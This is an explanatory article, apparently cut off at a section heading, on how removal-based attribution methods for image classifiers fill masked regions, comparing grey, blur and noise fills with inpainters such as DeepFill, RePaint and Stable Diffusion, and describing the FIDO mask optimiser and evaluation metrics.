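# Generative inpainting as the fill for masked regions in image classifier explanations

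## Removing part of an image to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). A classifier may give a photograph a 95% probability of being a "pomeranian", but that number doesn't explain how the classifier reached it, and a high score on a test set does not prove that the classifier relies on relevant features. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier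 could label all of those pictures correctly by detecting only the snow.

An attribution map is a common attempt to explain a classifier's prediction, using a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its contribution. One way to score a region is to remove it from the image, run the classifier again and measure how far the predicted probability falls. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) groups 26 existing methods as "removal-based explanations", and one of the main differences between them is how they remove features.

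A classifier needs a value at every position of its input, so hiding part of an image means replacing its pixels with others, called the fill. At first researchers mostly used a heuristic fill, made by a fixed rule, such as grey, random noise or blur. From about 2018 some turned to inpainters, generative models that complete the hidden part of an image from the visible part, so that the classifier receives something closer to an ordinary photograph. This change affects which parts of an image an explanation highlights and how large those parts are.

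### Grey squares, superpixels and blur masks

Three older methods matter most here, because researchers later fitted an inpainter to each of them. The simplest is a sliding patch. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score of a position is the drop in probability:

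score(r) = p(c | x) − p(c | x with region r in grey)

Here x is the image, c is the class under study and r is the region under the square. In one of their pictures, a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball". The procedure is slow. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29 × 29 pixel square across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 3 pixels. They had to run the classifier 4,356 times, once for each of the 66 × 66 positions, to produce one coarse map, which they then enlarged to the size of the image.

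A square cuts across whatever lies under it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works on superpixels instead: groups of similar pixels that form larger structures, as *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes them. LIME greys out a random set of superpixels, records the class probability, and repeats this many times with other sets. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

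predicted score = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_S z_S

Each z is 1 if its superpixel was kept and 0 if it was replaced with grey, and the coefficient a is that superpixel's attribution. The fit gives more weight to samples that resemble the original image, and a penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Agarwal and Nguyen used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Since 50 superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than 10¹⁵, the linear model is fitted to a tiny fraction of them.

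Both methods fix the shapes in advance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser find the shape. Their explanation is a mask m, a map with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, where 1 means kept and 0 means replaced. The classifier receives a mixture of the original image x and a fill image x̂:

Φ(x, m) = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂

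The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Fong and Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and blur as fills, and used blur for most of their results. Their blur varies in width from pixel to pixel, but later papers usually write the operation as a mixture of the image and one blurred copy. Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the whole mask at once, which took them 300 iterations per image. The resulting mask can therefore show that two distant regions matter jointly, which a single sliding square cannot do.

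What the optimiser should look for is a separate decision. Under the deletion objective, it searches for the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score fall:

minimise over m: λ‖1 − m‖₁ + p(c | Φ(x, m))

The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much of the image the mask replaces, and λ is the price of each replaced pixel. Under the preservation objective, the optimiser searches for the smallest region which, if kept while the fill replaces the rest, holds the class score up:

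minimise over m: λ‖m‖₁ − p(c | Φ(x, m))

Here the penalty applies to the pixels that are kept. Dabkowski and Gal call the resulting regions the smallest destroying region (SDR) and the smallest sufficient region (SSR). In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) keep the abbreviations but expand them as smallest deletion region and smallest supporting region.

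The two objectives can give very different regions for the same picture. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is just part of one seal's face, with the whiskers. This is enough for the classifier to label the image "seal" with over 90% confidence, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region is much larger. This makes sense when a picture repeats the same evidence, since one copy is enough to keep the label but every copy must be removed to change it. The destroying objective also places the fill on the object, while the sufficient objective places it on the background, and this difference matters greatly when an inpainter generates the fill.

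Masks of this kind can expose a mistaken association. For a picture that the classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi found that their mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They guessed that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, and looking through some of the pictures seemed to support this.

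### What goes wrong with a heuristic fill

All of these methods treat a drop in probability as a sign that the hidden region mattered, but the fill could also cause the drop. Agarwal and Nguyen show this with a photograph of a freight car, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered the probability to 0.391. One of LIME's random samples, which greyed out much of the background but left the car in view, lowered it to 0.003. If these drops reflected only the importance of the hidden regions, the background would matter far more to "freight car" than a sizeable part of the car itself.

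That could be true, but there is another explanation. The second picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's response to it may be arbitrary. Mucsányi and colleagues point out more generally that a model that relies on incidental cues can perform arbitrarily badly outside its training distribution. A grey fill cannot separate the two explanations, because it removes the background and adds unfamiliar grey shapes at the same time.

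No fill colour is neutral, either. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a classifier may treat a green patch as evidence for grass, which raises the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. The shape of the visible region can also count as evidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that a classifier may label an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas as "balloon".

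An optimiser makes this worse because it will find such accidents if they lower its objective. Fong and Vedaldi saw this in their early masks. One had structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp artefacts in the sky but left the pole that it should have removed. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changed a picture of a tabby cat almost invisibly to a person, yet the classifier no longer recognised the cat. Such a mask reveals a weakness of the network but doesn't help locate the evidence for "tabby cat".

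Both groups added safeguards to make it harder for a mask to exploit one particular fill. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values (total variation), and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict masks and varied the fill at random during training, using a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. These measures do not make the images realistic, and a penalty that favours smooth blobs also influences the shape of the explanation, regardless of how the classifier behaves.

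Blur may not remove enough. Dabkowski and Gal note that the broad, smooth areas that make up most of a seashore or a mountain range survive blurring quite well. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire ImageNet pictures and still measured an average probability of 0.32 for the original class, where random guessing would give 0.001. For many images, then, no blur mask of any size can bring the score close to zero.

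The remaining problem is that a heuristic fill takes little or no account of the surrounding pixels. If a grey square covers a patch of clear sky, the visible sky around it leaves little doubt about what lies underneath. Hiding the patch therefore removes almost no information, and the patch's score should be near zero. But the square introduces a new object with four sharp edges, and the classifier may well respond to that. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that occlusion gives an unbiased estimate of a patch's contribution when the pixels inside the patch are independent of those outside, and a biased one otherwise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

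### Averaging over what could have been there

A better question than "what if this region were grey?" is "what would the classifier predict if it had not seen this region?" Chang and colleagues write the answer as an average, and the same formula underlies most later work with inpainters:

p(c | x_rest) = E[ p(c | x_rest, x_r) ], with x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest)

The image x consists of x_r, the pixels in the hidden region r, and x_rest, all the other pixels. The region can be in several pieces. The term p(c | x_rest, x_r) on the right is the classifier's ordinary output for class c when it receives a complete image. The distribution p(x_r | x_rest) gives the probability of each possible content of the region, given the visible pixels. The expected value, E, is the average of the classifier's outputs over all possible contents, weighted by these probabilities. Statisticians call this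 averaging marginalising out x_r. The left side is the prediction with the region unseen, which an ordinary classifier cannot compute directly because it has no way to leave pixels blank.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a photograph shows a drake on a pond, the classifier gives "drake" 0.95, and the region to hide is the head. Given the visible body and water, suppose a drake's head belongs in the hole with probability 0.6, the head of some other duck with probability 0.3, and mere water (the bird has tucked its head away) with probability 0.1. If the classifier gives "drake" 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in these three cases, the average is

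0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64

and the head's contribution is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31. A grey disc in place of the head might have pushed the probability almost to zero.

In the drake example, the average measures the effect of hiding which head the bird has, rather than the effect of giving it no head. If the body identifies the species, most plausible contents for the region will include the right head. A region can therefore contain a striking feature of the object and still get a low score, because the rest of the picture already implies that feature. People differ on whether they want this from an explanation.

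Sarpong and Commey compare this average with two other interpretations of "absent" in the literature. A method can substitute one fixed reference value, as a grey patch does, or average over replacement values drawn without regard to the visible features. The second approach matches the conditional average only if the features are independent of one another. Two attribution maps made with different fills may therefore disagree without either being wrong, since they measure different quantities. This seems right, and it limits what comparing grey and inpainted fills can prove. It does not justify treating the grey-patch result as an estimate of the prediction with the region unseen, which is how people usually interpret it.

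Nobody can work out the conditional average exactly. A hole of 50 × 50 pixels with three colour channels holds 7,500 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the possible contents number 256 to the power 7,500. Nearly all of them are visual static with a probability close to nothing, and no formula exists for picking out the rest. An inpainter is useful here because it has learned from many photographs what tends to go with what. Write p_G(x_r | x_rest) for the distribution of its completions. Drawing K of them turns the average into something a computer can handle:

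p(c | x_rest) ≈ (1/K) × [ p(c | x_rest, x_r⁽¹⁾) + … + p(c | x_rest, x_r⁽ᴷ⁾) ]

This line contains two approximations. The first is that it averages over a finite number of samples, or just one if the inpainter returns a single picture for each hole. The second is that it substitutes p_G for the true distribution, and drawing more samples does not correct this. If the inpainter always fills the hole with grass, a thousand samples will all show grass. Chang and colleagues accept that the quality of the generative model limits how well their method, FIDO-CA, can perform. FIDO-CA combines this kind of fill with an optimised mask.

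In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues had already treated hidden pixels as unknown. They marginalised out one small patch at a time, using a simpler model than generative inpainting for what the patch might contain.

### Scoring an attribution map

Researchers cannot check an explanation directly, because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. They use indirect measures instead, and three of these recur in the experiments with inpainters.

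Localisation error compares the map with boxes that people drew around the objects. The experimenter applies a threshold to the map, draws the tightest rectangle B around everything above it, and compares B with the labelled box G by intersection over union:

IoU(B, G) = area shared by B and G ÷ area covered by B or G or both

An image fails if this ratio is 0.5 or less for every labelled box, and the localisation error is the share of images that fail. If a labelled box is 100 × 100 pixels, a rectangle of the same size shifted 20 pixels to the right shares with it 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together. The ratio is 0.67, so the image passes. A rectangle of 50 × 60 pixels around the dog's face, inside the labelled box, gives a ratio of 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.30, so the image fails. Dabkowski and Gal reached an error of 36.7% with masks for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, while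 a system trained specifically to draw boxes had reached 34.3%.

The main objection to this measure is that a method that looks for the smallest decisive region will often produce a small rectangle and score badly for doing what it was designed to do. Fong and Vedaldi said in advance that they did not expect their masks to be especially competitive on it. Petsiuk and colleagues add that the measure penalises a correct explanation whenever the classifier relies on context. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, a map that shows the road scores worse. The results also depend too much on the threshold. When Fong and Vedaldi tried three thresholding rules, the error of a rival method, excitation backpropagation, ranged from 38.7% to 46.1%, while their own ranged from 43.1% to 44.0%, so the choice of rule alone could change which method had the lower error.

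The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal proposed, needs no human boxes. The experimenter draws the rectangle as before, cuts it out of the photograph, enlarges it to the size of a full input and runs the classifier on it:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the area of the rectangle as a fraction of the image, p is the probability of the class for the enlarged crop, and the logarithms are natural. A lower score is better. A rectangle that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores log(0.2) − log(0.8) = −1.39. The whole image at the same probability scores log(1) − log(0.8) = 0.22. The floor of 0.05 on the area keeps tiny crops from getting extremely low scores, so a rectangle that covers 2% of the image is scored as if it covered 5%.

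Cropping has the advantage of needing no fill, but the rectangle must contain the entire salient region, so one stray speck in a corner can stretch it across most of the picture. Enlarging the crop also changes its proportions, so a long, thin rectangle is badly distorted when it reaches the classifier.

The deletion metric comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. The experimenter removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The metric is the area under that curve:

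deletion = ∫ p(c | x with the top fraction t removed) dt, for t from 0 to 1

If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 when 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels have been removed. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.225. A poorer map, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, gives an area of 0.54. Real evaluations take smaller steps. Agarwal and Nguyen removed 1,792 pixels at a time, which makes 28 steps for a standard image.

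The metric also needs a fill for the pixels it removes. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant value over blur because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the probability would hardly change. The metric therefore scores a map on images with growing flat patches, which are off-distribution images of the kind that inpainting is meant to avoid. A steep drop in probability may mean that the map marks the evidence the classifier uses, or that flat patches in those places happen to disrupt the classifier.

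## How inpainters fill a hole, and how well the fill removes an object

An inpainter G takes a photograph with a hole and a mask m that marks the hole, and returns a complete picture, x̂ = G(m ⊙ x, m). The mixture from the previous section, m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂, keeps only the part of x̂ inside the hole, so the visible pixels reach the classifier unchanged. An inpainter works from the visible pixels alone, so its fill changes whenever the mask does, whereas a blurred copy of the photograph is the same for every mask. G may be one line of arithmetic or a network that runs thousands of times for a single picture.

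### Local averages and autoencoders

The simplest inpainter uses a local average. Chang and colleagues replaced each hidden pixel with the average of the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window around it. This works well when a few scattered pixels are missing from a blue sky. But the window reaches only 7 pixels in each direction, so a pixel in the middle of a large hole has no visible neighbours to average. Chang and colleagues list this fill among their generative models, though it involves no learning from other photographs. It can extend a colour across a narrow gap but can't draw a missing feature such as a beak.

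A completion autoencoder is a neural network that learns to fill holes from other photographs. Its encoder reduces the damaged picture to a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder expands the code into a full picture. To train it, the experimenter cuts holes in intact photographs and adjusts the network until its output resembles the originals. Context Encoders was the first such network for large holes, according to *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018). It was trained to complete a 64 × 64 square in the middle of a 128 × 128 image.

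Training an inpainter on pixel error alone tends to produce blur. Suppose a hole in a photo of a lawn hides a ball that is white (1) half of the time and black (0) the other half. Always painting the ball white gives a squared error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, while always painting it mid-grey (0.5) gives an error of 0.25. Training therefore favours a grey ball, even though no training photo contains one.

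A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to this design. Its encoder outputs a range of possible codes, and the decoder turns one picked at random into a picture, so the same hole can be filled in different ways. Chang and colleagues used a completion VAE as one of their fills. They found that the decoder's mean prediction worked better than a random sample from it, but using the mean reduced the variety somewhat.

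### DeepFill: a rough guess, copying and two critics

Chang and colleagues, like Agarwal and Nguyen, mainly used DeepFill, a two-stage model built by Yu and colleagues. The first network takes a 256 × 256 image with a hole and its mask, and produces a rough fill. It is trained only on pixel error, so the fill lacks detail, but it gives the second network a complete image to start from. The second network refines the fill along two parallel paths. One generates content with ordinary convolutional layers, which combine each value with its close neighbours, and the other copies from the visible part of the image. A shared decoder merges the two.

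The copying path is there because convolution carries information only a short way at each layer. For one pixel to influence another 64 pixels away, Yu and colleagues estimate, a network needs at least six layers of 3 × 3 filters, even with the filters spread out to cover more ground. Their contextual attention layer compares distant places directly. It cuts the network's internal description of the image into 3 × 3 patches and measures how well each patch f in the hole matches each visible patch b:

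s(f, b) = ⟨f, b⟩ ÷ (‖f‖ × ‖b‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for patches with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The layer then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w(f, b) = exp(λ s(f, b)) ÷ Σ exp(λ s(f, b′)), with the sum over all visible patches b′

The constant λ sets how strongly the best match dominates. For example, if λ = 10 and three visible patches have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. The layer rebuilds the hidden patch as the weighted sum of the visible ones, which here is almost a copy of the first. It also pools the scores of neighbouring pairs, so that adjacent patches in the hole tend to come from adjacent places in the photograph.

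The fill depends heavily on what the inpainter can copy from the rest of the image. It fills a hole surrounded by water with more water, but DeepFill does badly when it has to draw a background around an isolated object.

The second stage also trains against two critics, which makes DeepFill a generative adversarial network (GAN). A critic is a network that learns to give real photographs higher scores than completed ones. One critic scores the whole image and the other scores the area of the hole. Training alternates between five updates of the critics and one update of the inpainter that raises the scores of its completions. The grey ball on the lawn would now get a low score, because it is easy to tell from a real one.

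Yu and colleagues also kept the pixel error. They tried removing it from the second stage and concluded that it was essential, although it tends to cause blur. They weighted each missing pixel's error by 0.99ˡ, where l is the distance to the nearest visible pixel, because the middle of a hole is harder to predict than its edge. Their largest training hole was 128 × 128 pixels, so a pixel at its centre counts about half as much as one at the edge (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

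On a set of scene photographs, PatchMatch, an older method that only copies patches, had a mean pixel error of 16.1%. The two-stage network had an error of 9.4% without attention and 8.6% with it. Yu and colleagues report these figures only for reference, since a fill can differ from the original and still be plausible.

### Diffusion: removing noise while putting the known pixels back

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the experimenter mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε,

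x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

and the network learns to predict ε from the mixture. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

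On its own, this gives a random picture with no relation to any particular photograph. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, turned such a model into an inpainter without retraining it. Their method puts the known pixels back at every step, with as much noise as that step calls for:

known = √ᾱ_{t−1} × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) × ε

hole = the result of one denoising step from x_t

x_{t−1} = m ⊙ known + (1 − m) ⊙ hole

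(The algorithm printed in RePaint lacks the second square root, although the variance given in its text requires one. The formula appears with the root in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a physics paper that uses RePaint to fill in the dead regions of a particle detector.)

Each denoising step works on the whole picture, so the known pixels influence what appears in the hole, but one pass isn't enough. In an example from Lugmayr and colleagues, a hole in a picture of a dog fills with fur that matches the coat but makes no sense as part of the dog. This happens because the noisy copy of the known pixels is made without regard to what the model has just generated, and the later steps can change the picture less and less. RePaint therefore adds noise to the combined picture after some denoising steps and repeats those steps, so that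 the known and generated parts can adapt to each other.

Lugmayr and colleagues checked that the gain came from this repetition and not just from extra computation. They compared completions with the originals on 32 ImageNet images using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Four passes over each step reduced LPIPS from 0.168 to 0.134, while using the same computation for a run with 1,000 smaller steps reduced it only to 0.161. Their final settings use 250 steps, jumps back of 10 steps, and 10 passes over each stretch. Under the published schedule, one completion takes about 2,400 runs of the network.

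RePaint isn't trained on holes, so it has no preferred hole shape, and different random noise gives a different completion. Lugmayr and colleagues showed people two completions of the same picture and asked which looked more realistic. Against RePaint, the second version of DeepFill won 29.7% of the votes on scene photographs with wide holes and 15.4% when every second row of pixels was missing. Handling any hole shape matters more for explanations than for photo editing, because attribution methods produce all sorts of masks, including ragged and scattered ones. In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) said that one reason they chose RePaint to test attribution maps of tissue images was that each attribution method gives a different kind of mask.

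RePaint inherits the biases of its underlying model. With a model trained on ImageNet, it draws dogs too often, which Lugmayr and colleagues attribute to the many dog breeds in the dataset. It also sometimes combines objects that don't belong together. If RePaint filled a masked region with a dog, an explanation method would count the dog's effect on the classifier as part of the effect of removing the original content.

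Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, reduces the computation needed by working on a compressed image. In the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), an autoencoder shrinks the image to a small grid of latent values, the diffusion model removes noise from that grid, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid, so each cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels. A text prompt can steer every denoising step through cross-attention, which lets each part of the grid use information from the prompt.

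The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion is the ordinary model trained further on images with holes. Its network takes the visible part of the image and the mask as additional inputs, so it learns to complete a picture. RePaint instead imposes the known pixels from outside the network. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used the inpainting version and found that it fills isolated, widely spaced pixels poorly, so they reduced each attribution map to patches of 16 × 16 pixels before inpainting. The difficulty probably arises partly because a one-pixel hole is much smaller than a cell of the model's latent grid.

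A prompt such as "a lake" also makes the model draw from contents that are plausible given both the visible pixels and the words, whereas the formula in the previous section conditions on the pixels alone. Prompts are therefore a poor fit for plain removal, but they are useful for steering the fill towards a particular class.

### What the differences mean for an explanation

| Inpainter | Completions of one hole | Suitable holes | Prompt | Cost of one fill | Gradients through the inpainter |
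|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local average | One | Narrow gaps | No | Negligible | Easy |
| Completion VAE | Many, or one from the mean | Similar to those in training | No | One network run | Feasible |
| DeepFill | One | Trained on single rectangles, accepts several holes | No | One run of both stages, about 0.2 s | Feasible |
| RePaint | Many | Any shape | No, but can take a class label | About 2,400 network runs | Impractical |
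| Stable Diffusion inpainting | Many | Connected regions | Yes | Typically dozens of network runs | Possible but expensive |

DeepFill was trained on rectangular holes, which don't match the shapes in attribution masks. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried its second version, which was designed for free-form holes, and their overall results did not change significantly. They reported knowing of no other public inpainter for both of the datasets they used. Availability strongly influenced which inpainter the early studies used.

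Some inpainters are too slow for some explanation methods. The sliding-patch procedure from the previous section needs 4,356 fills per image. DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per fill on a graphics card with 512 × 512 images, or about 15 minutes in total. RePaint would need more than 10 million network runs. Diffusion is much more practical for methods that need only a handful of fills per image, such as a test of a finished attribution map.

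Gradients matter only to methods that optimise a mask, and even these can do without a gradient through the inpainter. If the optimiser treats the fill as a constant, the derivative of the mixed image with respect to the mask at a given pixel is simply

∂Φ/∂m = x − x̂

and any inpainter will do. This shortcut leaves something out, because a different mask would also have produced a different fill. To include that effect, the gradient has to pass through G. DeepFill makes this feasible, since Yu and colleagues built the attention layer to be differentiable, although a mask of zeros and ones first needs a continuous stand-in. With RePaint the gradient would have to travel back through some 2,400 network runs.

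### Why one completion is not the average

In the invented drake example, the classifier's outputs for the three possible contents were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The formula uses their weighted average, 0.64, which no single completion gives. If an inpainter always drew the most probable content, the classifier would output 0.9 every time, and the head's contribution would shrink from 0.31 to 0.05.

DeepFill has no random input, so it always produces the same fill for a given image and mask, which may not be the most probable one. Chang and colleagues write their fill as a random draw from the distribution p_G, but with DeepFill, p_G puts all of its probability on one fill.

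Averaging the pictures first and running the classifier once doesn't help. A blend of a drake's head, another duck's head and bare water is off-distribution, much like the grey ball, so the classifier's output for it could be far from 0.64.

Averaging over an inpainter's random completions approaches the average of its own distribution, but slowly. In the drake example, the outputs scatter around 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a single completion is typically wrong by about that much. Averaging ten completions reduces the typical error to 0.10, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.03. With RePaint, a hundred completions of one region in one image take about 240,000 network runs.

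RePaint's draws may still come from the wrong distribution. In *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) analysed RePaint in a simplified linear setting. They found a bias that keeps it from recovering the true sample, even with only two diffusion states, and proposed a corrected version. Their proof doesn't establish how large the bias is for photographs.

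### Does the fill remove the object?

Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well four fills remove an object in 2020. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, outlined the bird in each with a segmentation network, and replaced everything inside the outline with one of the fills. They then checked how often Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, still gave the correct label. They also compared each altered picture with the original using LPIPS and MS-SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

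| Fill inside the outline | Still classified correctly | MS-SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| DeepFill | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

Blur fails to remove birds, since the classifier still identified more than a quarter of the blurred birds. Agarwal and Nguyen write that photographs with the object blurred or greyed out are 3 times more recognisable than inpainted ones. This holds for blur (26.4 ÷ 8.9 = 3.0), but the ratio for grey is only 1.5. Grey and DeepFill score almost the same on the two similarity measures.

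Noise gave the lowest recognition rate of the four fills, including DeepFill, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best fill. It leaves the bird's silhouette in place and adds a texture that occurs in hardly any photograph, so the classifier may be failing partly because the picture is off-distribution. DeepFill removes the silhouette and usually leaves a believable stretch of background.

The right target is above zero. If reeds and water suggest a heron, the average over plausible contents of the hole should still give "heron" some probability without the bird. The remaining 8.9% may come from such clues, from parts of the bird outside the outline, or from feathers that DeepFill copied into the hole. Photographs of the same places without the birds would help separate these causes, but the test didn't include any.

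This inpainter may also draw birds poorly. In a supplement to *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME maps more stable mostly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while LIME with grey was more stable for birds and medium-sized objects. They suggest that this matches what DeepFill can and can't draw, so the 8.9% might not apply to other kinds of picture.

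Chang and colleagues had already run the opposite test in 2018. They hid random pixels in 1,000 ImageNet validation images, filled them in, and measured the probability that a ResNet gave to the original class. Removing pixels at random should leave most of the evidence for the object intact, so a good fill should keep the probability high. The VAE and DeepFill did best, while the mean colour, blur and random noise did much worse. Chang and colleagues show the results only as a box plot, without the values. The test is also fairly easy for an inpainter, since a randomly hidden pixel often has visible neighbours that nearly determine it.

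Noise gave the lowest recognition rate when the whole bird was hidden, but it also preserved recognition poorly when most of the evidence was still visible. This suggests that much of its apparent success at removing the object comes from damaging the classifier's input in general. DeepFill did fairly well on both tests, lowering recognition when the object was hidden and preserving it when only scattered pixels were. The two tests used different classifiers and different kinds of noise, so the comparison is rough, but together they are better evidence for inpainting than the removal test alone.

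A more capable inpainter could do worse at removal. Lugmayr and colleagues observe that GANs are good at completing backgrounds and removing objects, which mostly requires repeating texture, but weak at drawing new things that make sense in the scene. RePaint is better at drawing new things. In one of their examples, it fills a large hole in a picture of a bar with a companion of a suitable age. If the hidden region had contained a person, this would put a person back. That is correct for the conditional average, since a person probably belongs there, but it is a failure for someone who wants to know how the classifier responds to a bar without that person.

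Cohen and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a class and found that, when the hole covered more than half of the image, the model often added another object of that class. They therefore kept their holes between 10% and 50% of the image. They had also checked which ImageNet classes the model could draw, by generating 20 complete pictures from each class name and keeping the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. Of the 1,000 classes, 661 passed when the classifier was a ResNet and 704 when it was a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier.

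This check tests whole images generated from a class name, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model would redraw a half-hidden object. Still, if Stable Diffusion can't produce a recognisable example of a class from its name, it probably won't often restore one inside a hole, and its completions will under-represent that class. Cohen and colleagues used a version built on weights from 2022, so a newer generator might well pass the check for more classes.

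## Optimising a mask around inpainted images

An optimiser that works with an inpainter needs a new fill for every new mask, and the mask has to specify which pixels the inpainter may use. Chang and colleagues designed FIDO (filling in the dropout region) to meet these requirements. It keeps the deletion and preservation objectives but searches over random binary masks, whereas Fong and Vedaldi adjusted a single continuous mask. FIDO-CA is the version that uses DeepFill.

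### Why the mask needs to be binary

Suppose a continuous mask has the value 0.4 at a goose's beak. With blur as the fill, the classifier receives a mix of 40% original beak and 60% blurred beak, which looks like a slightly less blurred beak. An inpainter has no such middle setting, because the beak must be marked as either visible or missing. If it is marked visible, the inpainter leaves it unchanged, so mixing the output with the original hides nothing. If it is marked missing, the inpainter may draw water there, and the classifier receives a faint beak superimposed on water. Hardly any training photographs look like that, so the image is off-distribution again.

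Newer inpainters still use a binary mask to define the region to fill. One example is *InverFill* (2026), a method for diffusion inpainting in as few as four denoising steps.

Binary masks are hard to search. A standard 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks, and gradient descent can't move a mask value gradually from 0 to 1 if nothing in between is allowed. FIDO instead adjusts probabilities, which can change smoothly even though the masks stay binary. Each pixel u has a keep-probability θ_u, and its mask value m_u is sampled independently, with value 1 with probability θ_u and 0 otherwise.

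### What FIDO minimises

FIDO measures the classifier's confidence in class c by its log-odds:

s(c | x) = log p(c | x) − log(1 − p(c | x))

The log-odds are 0 when the probability is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Once the classifier is nearly certain, the probability hardly changes but the log-odds still do, so the optimiser continues to receive a useful signal.

With 1 meaning kept, the two losses are:

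deletion: minimise over θ: E[ s(c | Φ(x, m)) + λ‖1 − m‖₁ ]

preservation: minimise over θ: E[ −s(c | Φ(x, m)) + λ‖m‖₁ ]

Here Φ(x, m) is the photograph with the inpainter's completion x̂ in the hole, and E is the average over random masks and, if the inpainter is random, over its completions. Chang and colleagues used the preservation loss for most of their experiments because the deletion loss gave more artefacts.

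The penalty λ is 0.001, so every 1,000 pixels add one unit of log-odds to the loss. One unit is the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, or between 0.95 and 0.98. Under the preservation loss, a patch of 1,000 pixels (2% of the image) is worth keeping only if it raises the score by at least one unit.

The formula for an unseen region averages probabilities, but FIDO's loss averages log-odds, which isn't quite the same. In the invented drake example, the weighted average of the probabilities was 0.64. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. So even with a perfect inpainter, FIDO's loss is closely related to the conditional average but does not estimate it.

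### A smooth substitute for the coin toss

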